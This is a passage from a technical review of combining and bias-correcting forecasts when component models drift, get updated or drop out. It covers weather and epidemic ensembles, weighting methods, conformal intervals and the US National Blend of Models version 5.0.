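Most past dates fall within a machine-learned model's training data, where its errors are smaller than on new data because training fits some of the noise. An ordinary regression shows how large the effect can be. With p coefficients and N training cases, the MSE averages σ²(1 − p/N) on the training cases and about σ²(1 + p/N) on new ones. With 20 coefficients and 100 cases, that is 0.8σ² against 1.2σ². If this model were combined with a second model whose MSE is σ², inverse-MSE weights fitted to the training years would give it 56% of the weight instead of the correct 45%. If the regression has a constant, its errors also average exactly zero over the training cases, so reforecasts for those years can't reveal any bias in today's forecasts.

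One remedy is to keep some years out of training. Schloer and colleagues withheld 2007 to 2011 for independent testing, which left them five fewer years of training data. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two existing machine-learned models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, that had no such withheld years. They used 456 start dates from 1981 to 2018, most of them in the training data, and 60 later dates. They expect the 456-date test to overstate the models' skill, but the 60 later dates were too few to estimate each model's average climate, which they needed to remove its bias.

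The measured effects of the overlap with the training years are small for some weather variables. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts from GraphCast and another machine-learned model with observations at 12 stations from 2016 to 2022. It found no clear loss of accuracy after the training years. But the root mean squared errors were close to 3 metres per second for all the models, including ECMWF's physical one, and errors caused by fjords and mountains could hide a modest loss.

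*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) reports a similar result for the start of the Indian monsoon. Its weights were estimated from years that overlapped with the training of two machine-learned models, which could have given those models too much influence. An earlier comparison of the raw forecasts found no evidence that the two models did significantly better in their training years.

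Fitting a correction to reforecasts for the training years looks less safe for temperature. Chen and colleagues cite Landsberg and Barnes, who found that two machine-learned models ran too cold in the northern winters of 2020 to 2025, with forecasts that resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. The correction could miss a bias of this kind.

*Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) adds that choosing a model's design or settings by its results on some past years inflates its measured skill in those years, even if it was not trained on them. The paper counts only years after training, and forecasts made in real time, as fully independent tests.

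A rerun can also use data that nobody had at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) compares epidemic forecasts that a Google system made for past weeks from revised data with forecasts that a US government ensemble issued in real time. The Google forecasts had their largest advantage, a 31% better score, in weeks when the most recent figure was later revised by 25% or more.

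Reruns can be even more misleading when the component is a language model that searches the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested one on past questions, using a search limited to earlier dates, but some of the documents it returned contained later information. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, was 0.24 with clean documents and 0.108 with documents that strongly leaked the answer. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. It is safer to compare two versions of such a forecaster by giving both the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The average difference between their probabilities can be measured immediately, but their accuracy can't be measured until the answers are known.

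### Adjusting the old correction by calculation

Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2020), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, proposed a way to update a correction without running the new version at all. They start from a correction of the form α + β × forecast, in which

β = (standard deviation of outcomes) / (standard deviation of forecasts)

and α = mean outcome − β × mean forecast. Suppose outcomes have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the old version's forecasts have 12 and 5. Then β is 0.8 and α is 0.4. If an update changes the forecasts to a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 4.5, the right values are 0.89 and 0.22. The old correction would make the new forecasts 0.8 too low on average.

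The correction depends on the model only through the mean and variance of its forecasts. Response theory, a branch of physics, estimates how such averages shift after a small change to a system's equations. The forecaster writes the update as an extra term in the old model's equations. Alongside each old forecast, a second, linear set of equations calculates how far the extra term moves the forecast from its old value. Averaging these deviations over many past forecasts gives the new mean and variance, which determine the correction's new α and β.

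Demaeyer and Vannitsem tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 20 variables. In one experiment, the true friction was 0.10, and the update changed the model's value from 0.12 to 0.11. Even after this small improvement, the old correction failed completely on the new forecasts. The calculated correction matched one fitted to the new version's own forecasts up to about four days ahead. Beyond that, no correction of this type helped.

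For forecasts up to two days ahead, 20 past cases were enough. But in this small model, 20 reforecasts with the new version did just as well, and Demaeyer and Vannitsem concede that their method can't really compete with reforecasting. The method also needs a linear version of the model and works only for small changes. It needs a formula for the change too, and many updates don't come with one.

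### Training on a record that spans an update

A forecaster can also fit one correction to data from both versions and let the regression account for the difference. An indicator variable D is 0 for forecasts from the old version and 1 for forecasts from the new one:

y = a + cD + wf + random error.

The indicator's coefficient, c, is the shift in the constant after the update, and the slope w is the same for both versions of the model. The forecaster needs errors from the new version to estimate c, so the indicator doesn't help on the day of the update. But it lets the forecaster keep using the old data to estimate w.

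Another option is to give new data more weight. For estimating a bias, the best weight on a new error relative to an old one is 1 + nδ²/σ², where n is the number of old errors, δ is the size of the jump in bias, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Doubling the weight on new errors is therefore best only if δ = σ/√n, which is 0.1σ for 100 old errors. Larger jumps need much heavier weights or an indicator variable.

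In *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) studied how the German weather service should train its corrections. They used forecasts of wind gusts up to 21 hours ahead at 170 stations and scored the forecast probability that gusts would exceed 25 knots. The archive spanned the three updates mentioned earlier, which brought a new method for the starting conditions (March 2017), a finer grid (May 2018) and ICON-D2 (February 2021).

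They trained neural networks, with an indicator for each update, on long and short records:

| Test period | Long training record | Short training record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 2010 to 2019 | March 2017 to 2019 |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | March 2017 to June 2022 | February 2021 to June 2022 |

The longer training records generally gave slightly better Brier scores, mostly because the forecasts distinguished better between windy and calm hours. Adding the latest observed gusts as inputs improved forecasts for the first few hours more than any choice of training record did.

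A simple regression gave the opposite result in preliminary tests. Fitting it separately at each station to data since the last update worked better than using a longer record with indicators. Estimating its five coefficients from the roughly 585 cases each station had since the update adds about 1% to the error variance. Older data could therefore reduce the error very little, and they brought in errors from a different model. A neural network has far more coefficients, so it gains more from extra data.

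The service's regression system, ModelMIX, used both an indicator and double weight on ICON-D2 data to handle the 2021 change. Data from the new model covered about 12% of the training period, and doubling their weight raised their share of the total weight to about 21%.

The study doesn't report the networks' results without the indicators, so it can't show how much the indicators contributed. Both test periods also began more than a year after the latest update, so they don't cover the first weeks, when losses are most likely. According to *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, corrections fitted to rolling windows often get worse for a while after a model change. In the temperature study by Lang and colleagues, the advantage of longer records disappeared at mountain sites for two years. The review nevertheless suggests that rare events may require a long record that spans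 model changes, because a short one contains too few cases.

Another option is transfer learning, which means training a network on the old data and then adjusting it briefly with the new. Primo and colleagues left this for later work. Evidence from weather models themselves is mixed. Moldovan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in AIFS, apart from rainfall, to more training data and to further training on more recent ECMWF starting conditions. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) describes a rainfall model trained on ERA5 but run from the US weather service's starting conditions. A short round of further training on the US data made its forecasts slightly worse, mainly for heavier rain, possibly because the model learned errors in those data.

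### Components that enter or leave the pool

A component can also disappear when a forecast arrives late, a model is retired or a survey participant doesn't answer. The usual response is to drop it and scale up the other weights to sum to one, which can make the combined forecast jump, as in the survey example in the first section.

Scaling up the remaining weights is also inefficient when some components resemble each other. Suppose three unbiased models have errors of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two and the third independent. The best weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49. If the second model drops out, scaling up gives the first 0.34 and the third 0.66, for an MSE of 0.55. The best weights are now one half each, with an MSE of 0.50. Nearly all of the missing weight should go to the first model, which carries much the same information as the second.

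Johnson and colleagues built this idea into a method for the European Central Bank's inflation survey. When a forecaster is absent, the method infers the missing view from the others. The absent forecaster's weight moves to colleagues whose forecasts usually resemble it, and the part that they can't predict goes into the constant. When someone joins, the method adjusts the other weights and the constant so that leaving the newcomer out would reproduce the previous forecast. They tested it on 16 forecasters over 57 quarters:

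| Method | RMSE relative to equal weights |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weights on those present | 1.00 |
| Missing forecast replaced by the forecaster's last one | 1.03 |
| Missing forecast replaced by the forecaster's average | 1.05 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 1.13 |
| Johnson and colleagues' method | 0.92–0.93 |

The newcomer's starting weight made little difference. Starting from zero or an equal share gave 0.92, and giving returning forecasters their old weights gave 0.93. Most of the gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. Unlike the benchmarks, the method also has a constant that changes over time and can absorb bias, so it is unclear from this test how much of the gain came from the way it handles absences.

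The alternative is to use only regular participants, which discards most of the survey's forecasters. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) counts 103 forecasters in the same survey between 1999 and 2019, none of whom answered every round. Excluding everyone who missed more than four rounds in a row left 18. The paper filled their remaining gaps with the average forecast of participants who had been about as accurate as the missing forecaster.

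With a small pool, a forecaster can test in advance the effect of losing each component by refitting the weights without it. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) did this with four models of next-day electricity prices in Germany and Spain. Removing the strongest model reduced accuracy the most, though the other three combined were still as accurate as that model alone in Germany and more accurate in Spain. Removing a model whose information largely overlapped with the others' made almost no difference. The forecaster can store the refitted weights for each case and switch to them on the day a component's forecast is missing.

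## Combining probability distributions when biases drift

Many component models forecast a whole probability distribution, for example a 5% chance of fewer than 200 hospital admissions next week and a 50% chance of fewer than 300. When a model's bias drifts, its distribution moves away from the outcomes. The way the forecaster combines the components affects whether the combined distribution is still wide enough to contain the outcomes.

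### Two ways to average

The forecaster can average either probabilities or quantiles. To average probabilities, the forecaster picks a value x and averages the chances that the components give to outcomes below it:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

A linear pool averages the probabilities that the component models give to the same outcome. Quantile averaging instead fixes a probability, such as 5%, and averages the values that the components attach to it. If one component gives a 5% chance of fewer than 200 admissions and another gives a 5% chance of fewer than 260, the averaged 5% quantile is 230.

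Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare the linear pool with the quantile average. Both have the same mean. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the components' variances plus the variance of their means, and the variance of the quantile average is never larger. If the components are normal distributions, the quantile average is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs.

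Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Model 1 forecasts N(0, 1), but model 2 has drifted too high by 2 and forecasts N(2, 1). Averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives N(1, 1), whose 90% interval runs from −0.64 to 2.64 and contains only 74% of outcomes. The equally weighted linear pool has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the disagreement between the models' means. Its 90% interval runs from −1.28 to 3.28 and contains 90% of outcomes.

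The interval's 90% coverage is exact however far model 2 drifts. The interval contains 90% of the pool, and because the two components lie symmetrically around its centre, it also contains 90% of each. But nearly all the misses fall below the interval, so an outcome that low is nearly twice as likely as stated.

The linear pool widens only when the component forecasts disagree. If both models forecast N(2, 1) when outcomes follow N(0, 1), both methods return N(2, 1), and the 90% interval contains 36% of outcomes. The linear pool therefore doesn't correct for a bias the models share, and neither do weights that sum to one.

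### Scoring a distribution

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval, is an incomplete measure, because a forecaster can always raise it by widening the interval. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes both position and width into account. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from F. The first term is the average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome. The second term offsets the part of that distance that comes from the distribution's own spread. Lower scores are better, and for a single-valued forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error.

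The table gives the coverage of the 90% interval and the expected CRPS for two equally weighted components with variance 1, when outcomes follow N(0, 1).

| Biases | Coverage, quantiles averaged | Coverage, probabilities averaged | CRPS, quantiles averaged | CRPS, probabilities averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 74% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| −1 and 1 | 90% | 98% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
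| 2 and 2 | 36% | 36% | 1.54 | 1.54 |

In the second row, the linear pool has the right coverage, but its CRPS is only 3% better than the quantile average's. Subtracting model 2's bias before pooling would improve the pool's CRPS by 30%. When the biases have opposite signs, averaging quantiles cancels them, while the linear pool is too wide.

Results on real forecasts are mixed too. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, used the growth and inflation distributions in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better than the linear pool, both when the pool was too narrow and when it was too wide. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Busetti that also favours quantile averaging when biases are large. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49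 studies that combined experts' judgements. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 of them.

According to Howerton and colleagues, a linear pool of well-calibrated distributions is too wide to be well calibrated unless the distributions are identical. If the components are overconfident and disagree somewhat, the extra width can improve the pool. A component with an undetected bias is in effect overconfident, so the linear pool is more attractive just after a model-specific drift and less attractive once the forecaster has corrected the bias.

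Epidemic forecasters usually submit a fixed list of quantiles, and they score them with the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. For quantiles q₁ to q_K at probability levels τ₁ to τ_K, the score is the average over k of

2(1[y ≤ q_k] − τ_k)(q_k − y),

where 1[y ≤ q_k] is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. An outcome 10 above the 90% quantile costs 18, while an outcome 10 below it costs only 2. The WIS also splits into penalties for forecasting too high, for forecasting too low and for width. A forecaster who tracks these three parts separately can see whether a rising score comes from bias.

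### Fitting the combined distribution

Bayesian model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues introduced to weather forecasting in 2005, corrects each component and then takes a linear pool. The combined density is

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + … + wₙgₙ(y),

where gᵢ is a bell curve centred on the corrected forecast aᵢ + bᵢfᵢ. The forecaster estimates the corrections, the weights and the width of the curves on a training period. The constants aᵢ remove both common and model-specific bias as it stood then. If one model's bias later shifts, its curve moves away from the others and the pool widens, as in the example. If all the biases shift together, the curves move together and the pool keeps its width.

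Regression on the ensemble's mean and spread fits one distribution instead, usually a normal one:

mean = a + b × ensemble mean, variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

Forecasters often choose the four coefficients to minimise the CRPS. According to *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, weather services widely use methods of this kind, and the temperature corrections that Lang and colleagues compared are one example. The constant a removes the average bias of the training period, and c absorbs part of any change in bias during that period. Suppose the ensemble mean ran 2 too high in the first half of the training period and has been unbiased since, with random errors of variance 1. The regression subtracts 1 from every forecast and sets the variance to about 2. The resulting 90% interval contains 91% of today's outcomes, although it is 41% too wide and its centre is 1 too low.

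Prediction pools choose the weights of a linear pool to maximise the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density that the pool gave to the outcome. Time-varying pools count recent scores more heavily or let the weights follow a hidden process, much like the moving weights described earlier. They shift weight towards less biased components but don't correct the components' biases.

Weights fitted to a stable period also weaken the protection that comes from disagreement between the models. Suppose model 1 has a fitted weight of 0.9 because model 2 has an upward bias of 2. The pool's 90% interval then contains 93% of outcomes. If the biases swap, it contains only 61% until the weights adapt. With equal weights, coverage is 90% both before and after the swap.

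A regression across components has a similar weakness. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) evaluated combined forecasts for the UK's nations and regions in May 2020. The regression did poorly where a component's structure or parameters had changed, because that component's forecasts jumped from those in the training data. In one case, a jump in the component with the largest coefficient increased the bias of the combined forecast.

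### Trained and untrained epidemic ensembles

The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub combined distributions every week while its component models changed. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests behind its choice of method. Teams forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, giving seven quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. All the ensembles tested combined these forecasts one quantile level at a time.

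The untrained ensembles took the plain mean or median of all the components. The trained ones were built each week in this way:

1. Compute every component's WIS over the last 12 weeks, relative to a naive baseline that carries the latest count forward, using only the data available at the time.
2. Keep the ten best components.
3. Give each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative WIS), and choose the θ that would have given the ensemble the best score over the same 12 weeks.
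4. Take the weighted mean or weighted median at each quantile level.

With θ = 5, a component with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with 1.2. The weighted median is the component value at which the weights, added up from the lowest value, reach one half. An outlier therefore has little effect unless it carries a large weight. A component with more than half the weight largely determines the result.

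Up to April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were still developing the methods, the trained ensembles beat the untrained median for both cases and deaths. They then fixed the settings and scored new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. For deaths, the trained ensembles still had a better average WIS than the untrained median and beat it in nearly every week. For cases, the trained mean's average WIS was worse than the untrained median's by about 2,005 weekly cases per state, and the trained median's was worse by about 2,387.

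Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistently the component models performed. Cases rise before deaths do, so the best models of deaths could predict turning points, and a few of them were consistently good. Cases had no such early signal. In June 2021 submissions from the strongest case model stopped, and the trained ensembles shifted weight to a model called Karlen-pypm. That July it was the only model to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. A few weeks later it was still predicting growth as the wave receded, and it had the worst score. The trained ensembles had raised its weight just as its forecasts began to fail. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

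An epidemic model's bias can depend on the phase of the epidemic. If a model forecasts growth well and peaks badly, its average error over the last 12 weeks is a poor guide to its error over the next two. Ray and colleagues calculated which weights would have been best each week, and found that one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. They suggest letting the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in cases.

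Capping each weight at 0.3 greatly improved the case forecasts in a test on past data, mostly near the peaks, and the Hub adopted the cap in January 2022. The cap made little difference for deaths, where no model had dominated. In the Hub's European counterpart, the trained ensembles were worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half of the models there covered only a few countries, so the ten best components often included very few forecasts for a given country.

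The plain median also beat the plain mean in most comparisons, because a few teams occasionally submitted very inaccurate forecasts. But the quantile ensembles' prediction intervals did not widen when the component models disagreed. Their case forecasts were too low on average, and their death forecasts were too narrow.

In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two kinds of pool on influenza forecasts. They combined forecasts of weekly US hospital admissions from 42 models in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, always weighting the models equally.

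| Ensemble | WIS | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 46% | 78% |
| Naive baseline | 47.1 | 50% | 78% |

The linear pool did especially well in the 2022–23 season, when unusual timing and a large peak made forecasting hard and other models were overconfident. Its median forecasts were no more accurate than those of the median ensemble, so the gain came from its wider distributions, as in the worked example. Shandross and colleagues expect the extra width to make its forecasts worse in quieter seasons.

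*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applied the Hub's weighting, including the 0.3 limit, to influenza admissions over three seasons. The table gives WIS relative to the untrained median, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Trained ensemble | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
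| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

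In each of the six columns, at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median, but no single ensemble did so in all six. The mean with a two-week window beat it in five, but in the sixth its score was 2.3 times the median's and worse than the naive baseline's. Each national figure rests on only 14 to 23 weekly rounds, and choosing the best of six schemes after seeing the results overstates its advantage. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks. For now they lean towards the untrained median, which the US public health agency uses operationally.

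That ensemble's intervals have also varied in coverage. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that its 90% intervals contained 86% of outcomes in 2023–24 and 76% in 2024–25. Frutos and colleagues found a smaller shortfall at state level in 2024–25, with 95% intervals that contained 91% of outcomes. They left out the first weeks of each season, which may explain part of the difference.

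### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a forecast's past errors. In the simplest version, a 90% interval extends above and below the next forecast by the 90th percentile of past absolute errors. This gives 90% coverage if future errors behave like past ones, but they don't when the bias drifts.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after each outcome. The target miss rate α stays at 0.1, but the forecaster builds the interval with a working rate αₜ and updates it by

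αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The rate therefore stays level only if one forecast in ten misses. A lower rate selects a higher percentile of past errors and so a wider interval.

For any data, the average miss rate over T forecasts is within (0.9 + γ)/(Tγ) of the 0.1 target. With γ = 0.005, that margin is 0.18 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.018 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak over a short record. In tests on daily share-price volatility, the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage over every two-year stretch. Fixed intervals sometimes fell far below it, as with the US mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The four shares shown were chosen from 12 because the fixed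 method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

The step size sets a trade-off between reacting quickly and keeping the interval stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the method to adapt to the size of the shift, and bounds the coverage error over short periods as well. Methods with similar coverage can still produce intervals of very different widths. In a simulation with an abrupt shift, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) compared methods that all aimed for 90% coverage. One had 90.5% coverage with an average width of 2.9, and another had 91.4% with an average width of 6.3.

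Widening a prediction interval does not remove bias from the centre of the forecast. Suppose a combined forecast has random errors of variance 1, and after a long unbiased period all the component models start to forecast 2 too high. The old 90% interval of ±1.645 now contains 36% of outcomes. To contain 90% again, an interval centred on the forecast has to extend 3.28 on each side, about twice the width needed after subtracting the bias. The forecast is still 2 too high, its MSE is still 5, and almost all the outcomes outside the interval fall below it.

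The recovery is also slow. If the past errors all date from before the shift, coverage takes about 50 forecasts to climb from 36% to roughly 70%. The mean of those 50 errors would estimate the bias with a standard error of only 0.14. Reaching 90% coverage requires a working rate of about 0.001, so a single miss pushes the rate below zero. The method then issues infinitely wide intervals until enough hits raise the rate again. This problem fades as errors from after the shift replace the old ones.

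A forecaster can avoid most of this by subtracting a bias term from the forecast before applying the conformal step. Another option is to use signed errors, so that the two ends of the interval can move separately. In the example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of errors made since the shift give an interval from 3.6 to 0.4 below the forecast, which has the right width and no longer contains the forecast.

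## A worked case: the US National Blend of Models

The National Blend of Models is the US National Weather Service's combined forecast, and its designers have had to deal with most kinds of drift. According to the service's *NBM Versions*, Congress ordered a blended forecast after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The first version, released in January 2016, combined three inputs to forecast temperature, wind and cloud over the mainland states twice a day. The blend now runs every hour and draws on more than a hundred models.

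*An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, by Geoff Manikin and Dave Rudack of the Weather Service, explains that local offices use the blend as a starting point for the first three days and adjust it. Four to seven days ahead, the blend serves as the official gridded forecast for the mainland with only minor edits, so a bad correction can pass almost directly into the public forecast.

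### One temperature forecast through the early design

Veenhuis (2015), in *Science Behind the National Blend of Models Temperature Elements*, set out the prototype's method. It keeps separate records for every grid point, lead time and weather variable, and repeats four steps:

1. Update each model's bias with an exponentially weighted average of its errors.
2. Subtract that bias from the model's new forecast.
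3. Update the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the corrected forecast's errors regardless of sign, in the same way.
4. Average the corrected forecasts with weights inversely proportional to their MAEs.

In Veenhuis's example, three models have MAEs of 2, 3 and 4. Their inverses add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12, so the weights are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

Suppose these models forecast 24, 21 and 27°C for tomorrow, and their estimated biases are +2, −1 and +1. The corrected forecasts are 22, 22 and 26°C, and the blend is 22.9°C. A simple average of the raw forecasts is 24°C.

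If the temperature turns out to be 23°C, the raw errors are +1, −2 and +4. With a forgetting factor of 0.05, the biases become 1.95, −1.05 and 1.15, and the MAEs become 1.95, 2.90 and 3.95. The weights change slowly, and here they are unchanged to two decimal places. They also stay closer to equal than inverse-MSE weights, which would be 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 if the root mean squared errors were also 2, 3 and 4.

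### The test at 335 stations

Before building the prototype, the developers compared weighting schemes on temperature forecasts for 335 stations from October 2008 to September 2012. The components were ECMWF's model, the main US global model and its ensemble, a Canadian ensemble and, for lead times under 84 hours, a US regional model called NAM. The developers first corrected each one with an exponentially weighted bias term, then combined the corrected forecasts in several ways:

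- equal weights
- weights based on the size of recent errors, absolute or squared
- ridge regression, which penalises large regression weights
- Bayesian model averaging, in a form that Veenhuis (2014) had designed to update its weights and spreads with running averages

They found that the MAE weights performed well and that more complex schemes brought diminishing returns. Veenhuis recommended the MAE rule because it was robust, was the easiest to run operationally and would set a competitive benchmark for later improvements. The rule also makes it easy to handle a missing forecast. If the third model in the example drops out, the weights of the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

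According to Veenhuis, the rule's weakness is that it ignores the correlation between the models' errors. Suppose the root mean squared errors are 2, 3 and 4, and every pair of models has an error correlation of 0.5. The MAE weights then give an MSE of 5.1, which is worse than the best model's 4. The best weights, 0.88, 0.16 and −0.04, give 3.8. The extra error from using the MAE weights instead of the best ones shrinks as the models become more alike in accuracy, and it disappears if they are equally accurate and equally correlated.

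The results are four-year averages, so they don't show how the schemes performed just after a model update or a change of season.

### What the blend learns from

The blend generally uses errors from the past 60 to 120 days, depending on the variable, and the weights change from one run to the next. Most grid points have no weather station, so the blend usually measures errors against an analysis, a gridded estimate of the conditions that occurred. Manikin and Rudack trace most odd features in the blend to odd features in this analysis. Because the blend corrects nearly every input towards the analysis, an error in the analysis becomes a bias shared by those inputs. At stations, the blend corrects towards the actual observations, so a station's grid point can stand out from its neighbours like a bullseye.

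Some variables, such as visibility and the chance of rain, have no analysis good enough for a bias correction. Forecasters and researchers chose the weights for these variables by judgement, and the weights stay the same from run to run. Manikin and Rudack call these choices very subjective and want to base them more on measured performance.

### The first heat wave of the season

In April 2026 Manikin and Rudack listed seasonal transitions among the blend's known problems. Their example is the first heat wave of the year, when the bias correction, trained on data from the end of winter and spring, raised temperature forecasts that were already hot. The forecasts also lay in the tails of the distributions that the correction used, which made the problem worse.

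In an invented example, a model's forecasts averaged 15°C over the past 60 days while actual temperatures averaged 17°C, so a bias term adds 2 degrees to each new forecast. If the model then correctly forecasts 33°C for the first hot day, the bias term raises the forecast to 35°C.

Quantile mapping does more damage. The blend fits normal distributions to temperature, and between two normal distributions the mapping is a straight line:

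corrected forecast = 17 + (5.5/5) × (33 − 15) = 36.8°C.

The slope of 1.1 came from spring days that were all much cooler than 33°C. If the other inputs also ran too cold in spring, the corrections will all err in the same direction.

The blend has no long archive, so its developers cannot use the obvious remedy of training it on the same season in earlier years. According to the National Weather Service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026), they cannot currently store the full history of so many inputs. Some inputs have reforecasts, but none of the high-resolution ones do. The developers have begun to explore repeating extreme cases in the training data, initially for maximum temperature, but they warn that too many unrepresentative extremes could push the correction the wrong way.

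For rainfall, the developers enlarge the sample by adding data from other locations to the latest 60 days of data, rather than using more years of forecasts. This supplies more cases of heavy rain, but all of them are recent.

### Version 5.0

The Weather Service upgraded the blend to version 5.0 on 5 May 2026, after moving the date back from 21 and then 30 April. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-24 Updated* (2026) lists these changes to the global and ensemble inputs, among others:

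| Input | Before | Version 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF's main model | 0.25° grid | 0.10° grid |
| ECMWF's ensemble | 0.50° grid | 0.20° grid |
| Canadian global model | 25 km grid | 15 km grid |
| Canadian regional ensemble | 15 km grid | 10 km grid |
| AI models: ECMWF's AIFS and the US AIGFS | not used | added at 0.25° for temperature, wind speed and rainfall |
| US short-range ensemble (SREF) | used | dropped |

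To produce probabilities, version 5.0 also replaced the exponentially weighted bias term with quantile mapping for temperature, dewpoint, apparent temperature and humidity at given hours, and for wave heights. A running bias term yields a single corrected number (Manikin and Rudack, 2025, *NBMv5.0 Overview*), while quantile mapping of many inputs gives a distribution.

Earlier versions calculated the single forecast and the probabilities separately, so the two could contradict each other. In one example from the webinar notes, the rainfall forecast was 9.84 inches, but the chance of more than 5 inches was only 4%. Version 5.0 takes most single forecasts from the probability distribution.

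This change brought consistency, but there was less reason to expect more accurate temperature forecasts. In Hamill's comparison, described earlier, quantile mapping had slightly larger errors than an exponentially weighted bias term. In April 2026 the developers called version 5.0 the most thoroughly vetted so far, but described its temperature and dewpoint results as "somewhat mixed". They had scheduled the formal field evaluation for 8 July to 30 November 2025, which includes autumn cooling but not spring warming.

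The developers accepted some new bias in the wind forecasts in exchange for better forecasts of damaging winds. The mean of the distribution had been too low for strong winds, particularly in the medium range. Version 5.0 uses past wind records to pick a percentile that is more likely to be right, which is often above the mean when strong winds threaten. Forecasts of light winds are now slightly too high, and their root mean squared error is somewhat worse.

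The inputs kept changing after the launch. On 12 May, a week after version 5.0 went live, ECMWF released the new version of its physical model described earlier. A 60-day sample would then have contained errors from both ECMWF versions until about 11 July.

### The July repair

The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-58* (2026) announced a set of bug fixes for 18 June that left the temperature correction alone. The repair of temperature and dewpoint came on 28 July with version 5.0.14. Its notice, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026), refers to anomalous values, especially during seasonal transitions and notably on coasts and the shores of the Great Lakes. It lists five changes:

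- The training sample gives less weight to older days.
- The current forecast becomes part of the sample.
- Quantile mapping applies between the 2nd and 98th percentiles, where it had applied only between the 10th and 90th.
- Beyond that range, a simple adjustment for the mean bias replaces a linear regression.
- The temperature and dewpoint products no longer use ACCESS, the Australian model.

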